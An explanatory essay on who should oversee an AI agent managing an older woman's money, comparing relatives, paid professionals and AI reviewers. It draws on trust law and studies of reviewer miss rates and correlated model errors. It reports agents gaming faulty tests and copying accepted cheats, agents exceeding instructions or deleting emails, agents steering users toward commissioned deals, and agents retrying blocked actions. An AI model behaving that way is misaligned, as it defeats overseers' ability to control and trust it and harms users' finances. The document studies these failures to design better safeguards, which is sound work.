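OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user nominates one other adult, who receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If that person declines, the user can nominate someone else. If OpenAI's automated systems detect a possible emergency, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves.

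A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text or notification in the app. It mentions self-harm as the general reason and encourages the contact to check in, but includes no details or transcripts of the conversation. The user can remove or replace the contact at any time, and the contact can leave whenever they want. The announcement came out as the release began and includes no figures on uptake.

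A financial version could work well for Ruth. If her agent prepared an unusually large payment, Ana might receive a message asking her to ring her mother, but she would not see the bank statements or letters. That would answer much of the objection that an overseer would invade Ruth's privacy. Choosing Ana early would also help. Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, argues that people find it easier to seek help if they have already chosen someone to turn to (quoted in Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults*).

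This arrangement is weak because the contact hears only what the provider decides to pass on. OpenAI has little reason to hide a possible suicide from a user's family, but a provider that earned a commission on Ruth's $1,100 insurance policy would have less reason to alert Ana to it. A New York monitor can ask the bank directly, but only if the monitor thinks to do so. Neither a monitor nor a trusted contact has a veto, so Ruth could ignore Ana's phone call.

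### What a professional would add

Several existing professions could supply an overseer. Some lawyers and trust companies act as protectors for a fee, and California licenses private fiduciaries to manage money for people who cannot do it themselves. Daily money managers do tasks such as opening the post, paying bills and checking bank statements. Their work is closest to reading an agent's log, whereas a protector is more used to deciding whether a large transaction should go ahead. Richard Whitt, a former Google lawyer, has proposed a new profession of "digital fiduciaries", who would owe their clients loyalty and care in their dealings online. If a digital fiduciary also ran Ruth's agent, she would still need someone else to check the agent.

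The cost depends on how much the professional has to read. Suppose a professional charges $100 an hour. The $300 a year in the earlier calculation would buy three hours, or fifteen minutes a month. If Ruth's agent took 60 actions a month, the professional could spend fifteen seconds on each. The same money would buy half an hour on each of six large decisions a year, which seems a much better use of it.

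Some evidence suggests that professional scrutiny finds misconduct. Of the 18 cases in which Dalley and colleagues saw signs of financial misbehaviour, the Public Guardian had brought 13, usually after its own investigation. The Office of the Public Guardian describes a case in which the attorneys refused to hand over any accounts. Its investigators went to the banks, found that the person they acted for was in debt, and concluded that the attorneys had probably misused the money. The court cancelled both powers of attorney and appointed a professional to take over.

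But investigations like this usually start with a complaint, and they are slow, while an AI agent could empty an account in an afternoon. The office took 198 working days on average to finish one in 2025–26, against a target of 70. It also supervises about 64,000 deputyships, in which a court appoints someone to manage the affairs of a person without capacity. Deputies must report every year, and the office took 22 working days on average to review each report, against a target of 15.

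American courts supervise guardians in a similar way, and some, including Minnesota's, employ auditors to check guardians' accounts. Whitton warned in 2007 that such supervision may be "more illusory than real" where courts ask for little information or lack the resources to read it.

Professionals can also be dishonest or careless. Whitton cites a lawyer who schemed to take an elderly widow's home and life savings. Crittenden, Bobitt and colleagues (2023), in *Power of Attorney Factors and Conditions Influencing Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, interviewed 31 people from 24 families in which a relative had exploited an older person. The interviewees complained of lawyers who had conflicts of interest or seemed incompetent. These accounts come from unhappy families and do not show how common such lawyers are. But a bad professional can do more damage than a bad relative, because a professional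 has many clients. The Office of the Public Guardian's lawyers have a separate procedure for attorneys and deputies who are the subject of several cases at once.

### Could either of them read the agent's records?

A careful amateur can check ordinary financial records. The New York State Law Revision Commission deliberately did not require attorneys to produce formal accounts, and thought that a cheque book, bank statements and card receipts might sometimes be enough. It describes a case in which an attorney claimed to have paid an older woman's rent, telephone bill and medical insurance in cash. The woman's cheque registers indicated that she had paid the same bills by cheque. The attorney had kept no records of the cash at the time, and had to repay her estate $163,000 plus interest.

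Ana could likewise compare the agent's log with her mother's bank statements to find payments missing from the log or described wrongly in it. This would not reveal a bad bargain like the $1,100 insurance renewal, where the two records might match. A professional who saw many clients' insurance bills would be more likely to notice that the price was high.

Working out why the agent chose the expensive policy would be even harder, and neither a daughter nor a trust lawyer is likely to be trained to do it. But an overseer could block the renewal and ask for three quotes without knowing why the agent chose that policy.

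Paying an overseer does not guarantee their attention either. The testers who let most of the dangerous commands through in Anthropic's experiment were professionals, and reviewing each action for fifteen seconds would encourage the same habit of approving everything.

| | Ana | A professional |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of Ruth | Knows her habits, friends and house | Knows what is in the file |
| Skill | Can match payments to bank statements | Better at prices, contracts and investments |
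| Conflict of interest | Inherits what Ruth does not spend | Earns more by finding more to review |
| Cost | Her time | $300 a year buys three hours at an assumed $100 an hour |
| Availability | Has a job and a life in another city | Keeps office hours, and has other clients |

### Three arrangements for Ruth

The earlier calculation used illustrative assumptions: Ruth's expected loss was $800 a year, and an overseer cost her $60 in wrongly blocked purchases and $80 in risk of abuse. To break even, each overseer would have to prevent a share of her losses equal to the fee plus those two costs, all divided by $800.

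If Ana worked alone and charged nothing, she would have to prevent only 17.5% of the losses to be worth having as overseer. That figure depends almost entirely on her honesty. It assumes a 0.2% yearly chance that she would abuse the role and cost Ruth $40,000. If the chance were 1%, she would have to prevent 57.5% of the losses. The calculation also leaves out the evenings she would give up and the quarrel that might follow if she blocked her mother's holiday.

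A professional working alone for $300 a year would have to prevent 55%, which would be hard in fifteen minutes a month. With a professional overseer, Ruth could take her trip without having to justify it to her heir. But suppose a scammer emailed a $12,000 invoice for roof repairs, and the agent prepared to pay it. A professional might confirm that the company existed and that the price was normal, but Ana would know that the roof was a year old.

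Ruth could also combine the two. Ana would receive alerts and could ask for records, like a New York monitor. She would have no veto, so she could object to the trip but not stop it. A professional would have to consent to the few largest transactions, and could call Ana before deciding. Ana would then catch the roofing invoice, and the professional would look into the charges on a $50,000 bond fund.

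If the professional spent half an hour on each of three decisions a year, the annual fee would be $150. Ana and the professional together would have to prevent about 36% of the losses, or 46% if involving a second person doubled the risk of abuse. That is less than a professional alone would need to prevent, and Ruth would not be relying on Ana's view of how she should spend her money.

The main danger is that each would assume the other was paying attention. Dalley and colleagues describe joint attorneys who did not know, sometimes by choice, what the other was doing. Ruth's instructions would therefore have to specify who checks what. Ana might compare the log with the bank statement every month, while the professional reviewed every payment above a fixed sum. Consent can also take time, and the agent may lose a good price while the professional is on holiday.

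This arrangement suits Ruth because she has a daughter she trusts and can easily afford $150 a year. Someone with $5,000 in savings and no close family would have nobody to fill Ana's role, and the same fee would take 3% of their savings every year.

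## Can another AI system be the overseer?

Someone with $5,000 in savings and no close family would struggle to find or pay a human overseer, but could probably afford an AI one. In *Designing AI Systems That Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called for a second layer of AI programs, which they named "AI guardians", to check that the first layer followed the law and human values. Providers have since built reviewers of this kind, but only for their own agents.

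### Reviewers already in use

Sentinel, the program that decides what Muse may do, is itself an AI agent. According to Meta, it runs on the same virtual machine (a simulated computer in Meta's cloud) as Muse, but the system keeps the two apart. Nothing Muse does on that machine reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it.

Suppose Ruth's agent were Muse, and the fake $12,000 roofing invoice arrived. Muse might read it, fill in a payment form and try to submit it. The form could not leave the machine until Sentinel had decided whether to allow the payment, block it or ask Ruth. Since purchases count as sensitive, Sentinel would normally ask her.

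OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait and deleted the emails. A separate reviewer with its own copy of the instruction could have stopped the deletion.

But Muse and Sentinel are only partly separate. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) describes a flaw, reported by an outside researcher, that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Sentinel runs on that machine too, so one break-in might compromise both. An overseer on another company's computers would not share that weakness.

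Anthropic has published error rates for the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, simple rules let through harmless actions, such as reading a file, and riskier ones go to a separate model, which makes a quick yes-or-no judgement. If that judgement is to block, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

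When Anthropic tested this reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if Ruth told her agent to "sort out the insurance", a reviewer might take that as permission to cancel her old policy before the new one starts.

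besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with much worse results. The test placed things the agent was allowed to touch next to similar things it was not. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 oversteps, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate actions. The testers were looking for the reviewer's limits, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary use. But people often give vague instructions, and Ruth could easily do worse than 17%.

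Sentinel and auto mode each belong to the company whose agent they check. Meta also hosts the machine that Sentinel runs on. Company policy bars Meta from looking at users' data on that machine, but the technology does not yet prevent it, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026), which cites WIRED.

Neither reviewer removes the provider's conflict of interest. If the agent renewed Ruth's insurance for $1,100 without telling her about the $700 quote, it would not have deleted or leaked anything, so a reviewer built to stop destructive or unauthorised actions would probably allow the renewal. The published error rates therefore don't measure how well these reviewers would protect her from steering.

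### The case for an AI overseer

An AI overseer could read every action, which a professional paid $300 a year could barely do. If we assume each AI review costs one cent, checking 60 actions a month would cost $7.20 a year. The AI could also review a payment before it went out, at any hour, while Ana or a professional might take a day to reply.

An AI overseer would not get tired, either. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

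The experiment also indicates that a person adds little by checking everything the AI has already checked. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 13.6% of the commands overall. If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Adding the testers' actual refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Someone who examined a few selected cases might well do better than testers clicking through a long session.

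### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Ruth could make an AI overseer more independent by choosing one that runs on a different company's model. This would protect her from the provider's conflict of interest, but the overseer would catch more of the agent's mistakes only if the two models tended to go wrong in different cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In another dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

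Using a different company's model made little difference. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other known features, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first set, and 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Ruth would presumably want an accurate overseer, so she might have to accept one whose errors resembled her agent's.

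These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. They do not measure how likely an overseer is to miss a bad action by the agent, and exam questions are very different from household payments.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues studied a task closer to an overseer's, in which one model judges another's work. They first needed a fair measure of similarity, because two very accurate models will agree most of the time simply by both being right. For yes-or-no decisions, the measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) comes down to

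similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of decisions. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independent and identical. When one model is wrong, there is then a 55% chance that the other is wrong too.

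Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark written answers by 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a Llama model, made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

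They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, today's much stronger models may be less independent of one another than the models in these studies. The researchers found a correlation between similarity and generous marking, but could not establish that similarity causes the generosity.

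Adding more AI overseers would not get around the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

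9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so the models' errors may overlap less on clearer cases. Still, a panel of nine would cost Ruth nine times as much as one good model and might catch hardly any more.

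A model can also be lenient towards its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them rate the same actions in two settings. Each action appeared either earlier in the conversation as the model's own, or in a new conversation as material from the user. Models often rated the action safer or more correct when it appeared to be theirs. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction.

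Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the leniency seems to come from judging an action within the conversation that produced it. A provider can avoid much of this leniency by having the reviewer start in a new conversation, even if the reviewer and the agent use the same model.

### When blocking an action is not enough

An overseer can catch a bad action without changing what agents do next. This would matter if Ruth's agent split a large job among several agents or kept notes that they all read.

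*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents had to solve programming problems, with an automatic test checking their code. Each test included one wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned that wrong answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, often labelled to show whether the system had accepted it.

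Ruth might set a similar trap by asking for a flight under $200 with a checked bag when no such flight exists. An honest agent would report that, while a cheating agent might book a $190 ticket without the bag and mark the task as done.

The share of agents that cheated rose from 4% when the record contained only honest work to 94% when it included a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

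Vaid also tested whether an AI reviewer could stop cheating from spreading. The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that could see it then cheated. Vaid lists no comparison group for this experiment, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway. In a separate experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. With an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it.

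The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, yet it recognised 171 of 172 cheats. So a model may break a rule while trying to finish a task but recognise the same breach when its only job is to check. The studies of correlated errors, however, mostly tested knowledge and judgement, where a model that does not know the right answer cannot recognise a wrong one. An overseer running on the agent's own model may therefore be good at catching payments over Ruth's limit but poor at spotting plausible fake invoices.

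Repeated attempts are a problem even for a good reviewer. Suppose it misses 20% of bad actions, and the agent tries three versions of the same bad payment. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Claude Code stops and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. For payments, an overseer might want to stop the agent after the first block.

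Restarting the agent may also help. When Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Ruth's overseer could therefore restart the agent after a serious breach and delete the blocked attempt from its notes, although Vaid leaves the effect of deletion to future research.

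### What a shared blind spot costs

A reviewer's published miss rate can be misleading if it shares blind spots with the agent. **The figures in this example are assumptions.** Suppose an overseer misses 20% of bad actions when its errors are independent of the agent's. Suppose also that in half of cases the agent went wrong because of a blind spot that the overseer shares, so the overseer is certain to miss the mistake too. It then misses

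0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, or 60%.

Reducing the overlap in blind spots helps much more than improving the overseer in other ways. If the overseer missed only 10% of the independent cases, it would still miss 55% of all cases. If it instead shared the agent's blind spot in only a quarter of cases, it would miss 40%.

Kohli's results offer a rough check on the assumption of one half. When two models have the same error rate, the correlation between their errors equals the shared portion in this calculation. Kohli's average correlation was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Nearly all pairs combined models from different companies. With 0.39 in place of 0.5, the overseer misses about 51%. It misses 33% with the lowest value and 68% with the highest.

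Ruth's expected loss in the earlier calculations was $800 a year. Suppose an AI overseer costs $20 a year to run. Wrongly blocked purchases still cost $60, and the risk of abuse still costs $80 because whoever runs the overseer could misuse it. An overseer that missed 60% of these losses would prevent $320 a year at a total cost of $160. It would stop being worthwhile if it shared the agent's blind spot in more than three-quarters of cases.

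### Three ways to build one

The simplest design is a reviewer from the agent's own provider. It compensates for an inattentive user and keeps its own copy of instructions that the agent might lose. If it starts from a clean conversation, it also avoids most of a model's leniency towards its own actions. However, it does not address the provider's conflict of interest. The 60% may also be too high for this design, because the $800 covers only losses that get past the provider's existing checks. Another reviewer built on the same model would mostly get cases that those checks had already missed.

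If the overseer used a different provider's model, another company would control its rules and computers. A break-in at Meta would no longer disable the overseer, and the overseer's owner would earn nothing from Ruth's insurance unless the two companies had a commercial arrangement. The research suggests that the agent and the overseer would share only modestly fewer mistakes. Ruth would need to find out which model the overseer uses, because two brands can run on the same one.

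Programmers already use one company's AI to review another's work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 proposed code changes that were written by one AI product and reviewed by at least one AI product. In 45,269 of them, a different product did some or all of the reviewing. Three of the four products that could be compared left 58–65% more comments on average on their own work than on other products' work, although a minority of heavily commented changes accounted for most of the gap. These results don't suggest that AI products review their own work more leniently, but the study did not measure which reviewers caught more mistakes.

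These reviewers mostly comment on code. To oversee Ruth's agent, an outside model would need Sentinel's power to hold an action before it leaves the machine. Meta's launch statement does not mention any way for another company to get that power.

The remaining design uses an AI as a filter and passes selected cases to a person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a version in which that person is the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay within limits that the software enforces automatically. A separate AI reviews the other 720, approves 713 and denies 7. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of the denied actions, and for the other three it stops and asks the user.

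In tests with artificial examples, this reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped and 99.3% of three serious kinds of attack that used hidden instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security.

Ruth could send the referred cases to Ana or a professional instead of answering them herself. But if her agent took 60 actions a month and referred them at OpenAI's rate, the human overseer would receive roughly one case every five years. Her agent would probably do riskier things than edit code, so it might refer cases more often.

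A person who sees only the cases the AI flags as suspicious cannot make up for the AI's blind spots, because the AI will not flag a fake invoice that looks genuine to it. Referring cases on which several models disagree would help, but in Kohli's study all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong about 29 of them. Some cases therefore have to reach the person under a fixed rule, such as one based on payment size, regardless of the AI's assessment.

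Suppose a professional reviews three large transactions a year for $150, these transactions account for 70% of the losses the AI would miss, and the professional catches half of those losses. If the AI alone misses 60% of losses, the two together miss 0.6 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 39%. If the AI alone misses 51%, the combined figure is 33%.

| Overseer | Weaknesses it removes | Losses missed | Ruth's yearly gain |
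|---|---|---|---|
| AI from the agent's provider | User's inattention, lost instructions | 60% | $160 |
| AI from a different provider | Also the provider's control of the reviewer, and some shared mistakes | 51% | $230 |
| Agent's provider's AI, plus a professional | User's inattention, lost instructions, and some AI blind spots in large transactions | 39% | $178 |
| Different provider's AI, plus a professional | All of the above, in part | 33% | $224 |

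On these assumptions, the professional is worth the $150 only if the AI alone would miss more than about 54% of losses. The $6 difference between the two designs that use a different provider is far too small to decide between them.

The choice is easier for the person with $5,000, whose expected loss is $100 a year at the same 2% yearly chance of losing everything. A $150 professional would cost more than that. An AI that missed 51% of losses would save them about $49, less $20 to run it and $10 for the risk of abuse. That leaves $19 a year to cover the inconvenience of purchases it wrongly blocks.

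## What should the overseer see and be able to block?

An overseer with a veto needs to know what counts as a good reason to use it. If Ruth's agent tried to spend more than her limit, it would break her instructions, and hardly anyone would mind if the overseer stopped it. The $1,100 insurance renewal breaks no instruction but is a bad deal. Trust lawyers have disagreed about whether a protector may veto a lawful decision because it seems unwise. In March 2026, the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda and several other places, answered this question.

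### A family fortune in Bermuda

A businessman known in court as Mr X and several relatives began setting up trusts in the 1950s, which came to hold billions of pounds, including a large shareholding in one company. Around 1990, Bermudian companies that the family barely knew replaced many of the English trustees. Two Jersey companies then became the trusts' protectors. The trustees needed the protectors' written consent to pay capital to a beneficiary, or to sell or vote the large shareholding (Privy Council judgment in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, Briggs and Richards, 2026).

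From 2017 the trustees worked on a plan to divide the fortune between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two-thirds and one-third. The protectors were likely to refuse. They thought the division unfair, were unsure whether anyone could reverse it later, and feared that the shares would lose value unless the branches agreed on how to vote and sell them. None of these objections made the plan illegal, so the trustees asked a Bermuda court whether the protectors could refuse on such grounds.

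The branch due to receive the larger share argued that the protectors had only a "narrow role". A protector in this role asks whether reasonable, properly informed trustees could have made the decision. If they could, the protector must consent, even if the decision looks like a mistake. The other branch argued for a "wider role", in which protectors judge the merits of a proposal for themselves and may refuse it even if it is lawful.

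In 2021 and 2023, two Bermuda courts chose the narrow role. The judges saw the trustees as the people who ran the trusts and the protectors as watchdogs. A protector who could refuse any decision would in effect be making the decisions. The family would also be paying two sets of professionals to consider the same question. If the trustees and protectors reached different but reasonable answers, there would be no clear way to break the deadlock, whereas a judge can settle a dispute about lawfulness.

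The Privy Council unanimously overturned these rulings. The trustees needed consent, and nothing in the trust deeds limited the protectors' reasons for withholding it. Briggs and Richards compared this to a lease under which tenants need the landlord's consent to keep a pet. The landlord can refuse for almost any reason unless the lease or a statute requires the refusal to be reasonable. As fiduciaries, the protectors had less freedom than a landlord, but they could judge the merits and still be loyal to the beneficiaries.

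Other parts of the deeds fitted the wider role better. The protectors could give up their veto permanently, which would be strange if their job was to stop illegal acts. If the protectors disagreed with each other, the trustees could go ahead after listening to them all, even if one thought the plan was illegal. The trustees needed consent for only a few important decisions, although a check on legality would be useful for every decision. Briggs and Richards accepted that the wider role could lead to deadlock, but regarded this as part of the design and expected both sides to look for common ground.

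The ruling depended on the wording of these deeds, and both branches agreed that a settlor may choose either role. Ruth could choose what her overseer may veto, and she should put it in writing. If her contract required only the overseer's "consent", a court might read it as the Privy Council read the deeds, although that ruling concerned trusts, not AI service contracts.

### Two vetoes over an agent

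For an agent, the narrow role becomes a "mandate veto", which stops actions that Ruth's instructions don't allow. The wider role becomes a "merits veto", which stops actions that they allow but that look unwise. The match is not exact, because a protector in the narrow role can also refuse an irrational decision. The mandate veto could cover such decisions if Ruth's instructions prohibited plainly absurd purchases, such as forty bags of cat litter for someone with no cat.

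For a mandate veto, the overseer needs only Ruth's instructions, the exact action and enough of the agent's recent history to notice, for instance, that three payments of $4,000 to one builder together exceed a $10,000 limit. Software can do most of this checking in seconds. Ruth can also predict what the veto will stop, and she can still have her agent do things her overseer considers silly.

But a mandate veto would not stop the expensive insurance renewal, or any other steering that stays within the mandate. Ruth also cannot foresee everything when she writes her instructions. Sir Michael Birt, a judge in Jersey, made a similar point about trusts in the 2021 Piedmont case, which Briggs and Richards discuss. A settlor may not want young grandchildren to receive too much money too early. Trustees who gave one of them a large sum would probably be acting lawfully, and a protector in the narrow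 role could not stop them.

A merits veto takes more work, because the overseer has to understand Ruth's finances and plans and know what things ought to cost. Macfarlanes' *The role of the protector* warns that protectors may now have to go through the same decision-making process as trustees, which can be slow and expensive. The law firm, which acted for a party on the losing side, expects many families to change or remove their protectors' powers as a result. Briggs and Richards saw no evidence about how much time or money the wider role would take, and thought any extra cost would be small for trusts of this size.

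That is less reassuring for someone with $400,000. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, an hour of review costs about 0.2% of a $60,000 investment but a third of a $300 purchase.

Briggs and Richards' point about the short list of decisions suggests that Ruth could combine the two kinds of veto. An AI reviewer could have a mandate veto over every action, and a person could have a merits veto over a few important ones. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer caught nearly every breach of a clear rule, but models seem less reliable at checking each other's judgement.

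The overseer should also leave the agent some discretion. Birt held that a protector may often have to consent to a decision that benefits the beneficiaries, even if the protector would have chosen something better. Ruth's overseer could apply a similar test and refuse a proposal only if it seems likely to leave her clearly worse off than an obvious alternative, such as doing nothing.

### From a proposal to a decision

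The process would start with a list of reserved actions that the agent may not take without the overseer's consent. The framework proposed in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) requires an explicit oversight rule for five kinds of action: transferring money, deleting things, handling passwords and other credentials, changing permissions, and sending messages to outsiders. The rule can differ for each kind.

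The stakes of an action alone are a poor guide to whether the overseer should see it or be able to block it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes a study of students using the agent OpenClaw. The students responded to the task that the researchers had presented as having the highest stakes in about the same way as to the low-stakes ones. They were warier of a different task, plausibly because its effects were irreversible or visible to other people, though the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

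Reversibility matters for Ruth's money too. If her agent wrongly moves $50,000 into a bond fund, she can sell the fund, perhaps at a loss of a few hundred dollars. If it pays $12,000 to a fake roofing company, she may never get any of it back. Her list might therefore look like this, with sums and times that are only suggestions:

| Reserved action | Waiting period | If the overseer does not answer |
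|---|---|---|
| Paying more than $5,000 to someone new | 2 days | Agent does not pay, and asks Ruth |
| Buying an investment that Ruth cannot sell within a month | 14 days | Agent does not buy, and asks Ruth |
| Moving more than $25,000 between investments she can easily sell | 3 days | Agent goes ahead |
| Renewing essential insurance at a price more than 20% higher | 3 days | Agent renews if the cover would otherwise lapse |
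| Deleting financial records or giving someone access to an account | 2 days | Agent does nothing, and asks Ruth |

The limits should apply to monthly totals, so that the agent cannot avoid them by splitting a payment.

Such a list does not guarantee better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but often said yes when the agent asked, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in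 this group.

The group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than an automatic reviewer. Yan compared whole designs, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones a decision. Ruth should use "never" for anything she is sure about, such as lending money to strangers, and leave the cases that need judgement to the overseer.

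Before taking a reserved action, the agent would send the overseer a notice. California has a similar procedure for trusts. Under *Probate Code section 16501*, a trustee can choose to tell certain beneficiaries about a planned action. *Probate Code section 16502* requires the notice to describe the action, explain the reasons for it, name someone who can answer questions, and allow at least 45 days for objections. An agent's notice should also disclose any commission, list the alternatives the agent rejected, and explain how Ruth could reverse the action.

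Forty-five days would be far too long for most of what an agent does. Two days might be enough for a payment. Two weeks seems more suitable for a contract that ties up Ruth's savings, and would also give her time to reconsider.

Silence has opposite effects in the two legal examples. Mr X's trustees needed written consent, so they could not act if the protectors failed to reply. California's *Probate Code section 16503* protects a trustee from later claims by the beneficiaries if nobody objects in time. In a 2016 proposal, the State Bar of California described this as indirect consent and noted that beneficiaries could object by ticking a box, without giving reasons. The protection does not cover claims by a child or an incompetent adult unless a guardian or conservator received notice.

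Suppose Ruth's overseer misses one notice in ten. If silence counts as consent, one bad proposal in ten goes through unread, and if it counts as refusal, one good proposal in ten is held up. For a payment Ruth could not recover, a delay is usually the smaller harm. Counting silence as consent would also let a scammer who knew the overseer was on holiday send a fake invoice then. But counting silence as refusal might leave Ruth without home insurance.

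If a pipe bursts, Ruth's agent should be able to call a plumber without waiting. Mr X's protectors could waive the need for their consent, for one decision or a group of decisions, and Ruth's overseer could similarly agree in advance to emergency repairs of up to $2,000. But the agent should not skip the waiting period just because someone says a request is urgent. A stranger got other agents to hand over 124 emails by claiming urgency.

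The agent also needs instructions for when Ruth has no overseer, perhaps because the professional has retired. The Bermuda trusts did not require consent when there was no protector. Under that rule, Ruth's agent would have the most freedom when nobody was watching it. It should send its requests to Ruth while she has no overseer.

If the overseer refuses a proposal, the agent could revise it once. More attempts would give a bad proposal more chances to be approved by mistake. After a second refusal, the agent could appeal to Ruth. It should show her the overseer's reasons verbatim, because a summary by the agent could bias her decision.

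Disagreements in trusts are harder to resolve. In California, a trustee or beneficiary can go to court after an objection, and a beneficiary who objects has to prove that the action should not go ahead. Ruth, by contrast, can normally settle the matter by saying yes or no. The Bermuda courts' worry about deadlock is therefore a weaker argument against a merits veto over an agent, at least while Ruth is well enough to decide.

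Macfarlanes' lawyers point out that a protector's refusal may be final in practice if trustees have to act before the end of the tax year. The deadline can pass before the disagreement is resolved. Ruth's agent should therefore send its notices early, though she will still lose some offers that expire within hours.

### Blocking an action or ordering another

An overseer with only a veto can keep things as they are but can't order the agent to sell the bond fund or buy a different one, which would take a power of direction. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2019), one state's version of a model law, allows a settlor to give an outsider either power over a trustee.

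According to the official comments on the model law, the trustee's duties depend on the outsider's power. If the outsider orders the trustee to buy a security, the trustee must buy it within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, but need not assess whether the investment is prudent. If the outsider has only a veto, the trustee must still choose carefully what to propose, so two parties consider the investment instead of one.

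A power of direction would also be more dangerous than a veto if misused. A dishonest overseer, or a thief with the overseer's password, could order Ruth's agent to invest $60,000 in a friend's company. With only a veto, they could block her payments but not redirect them.

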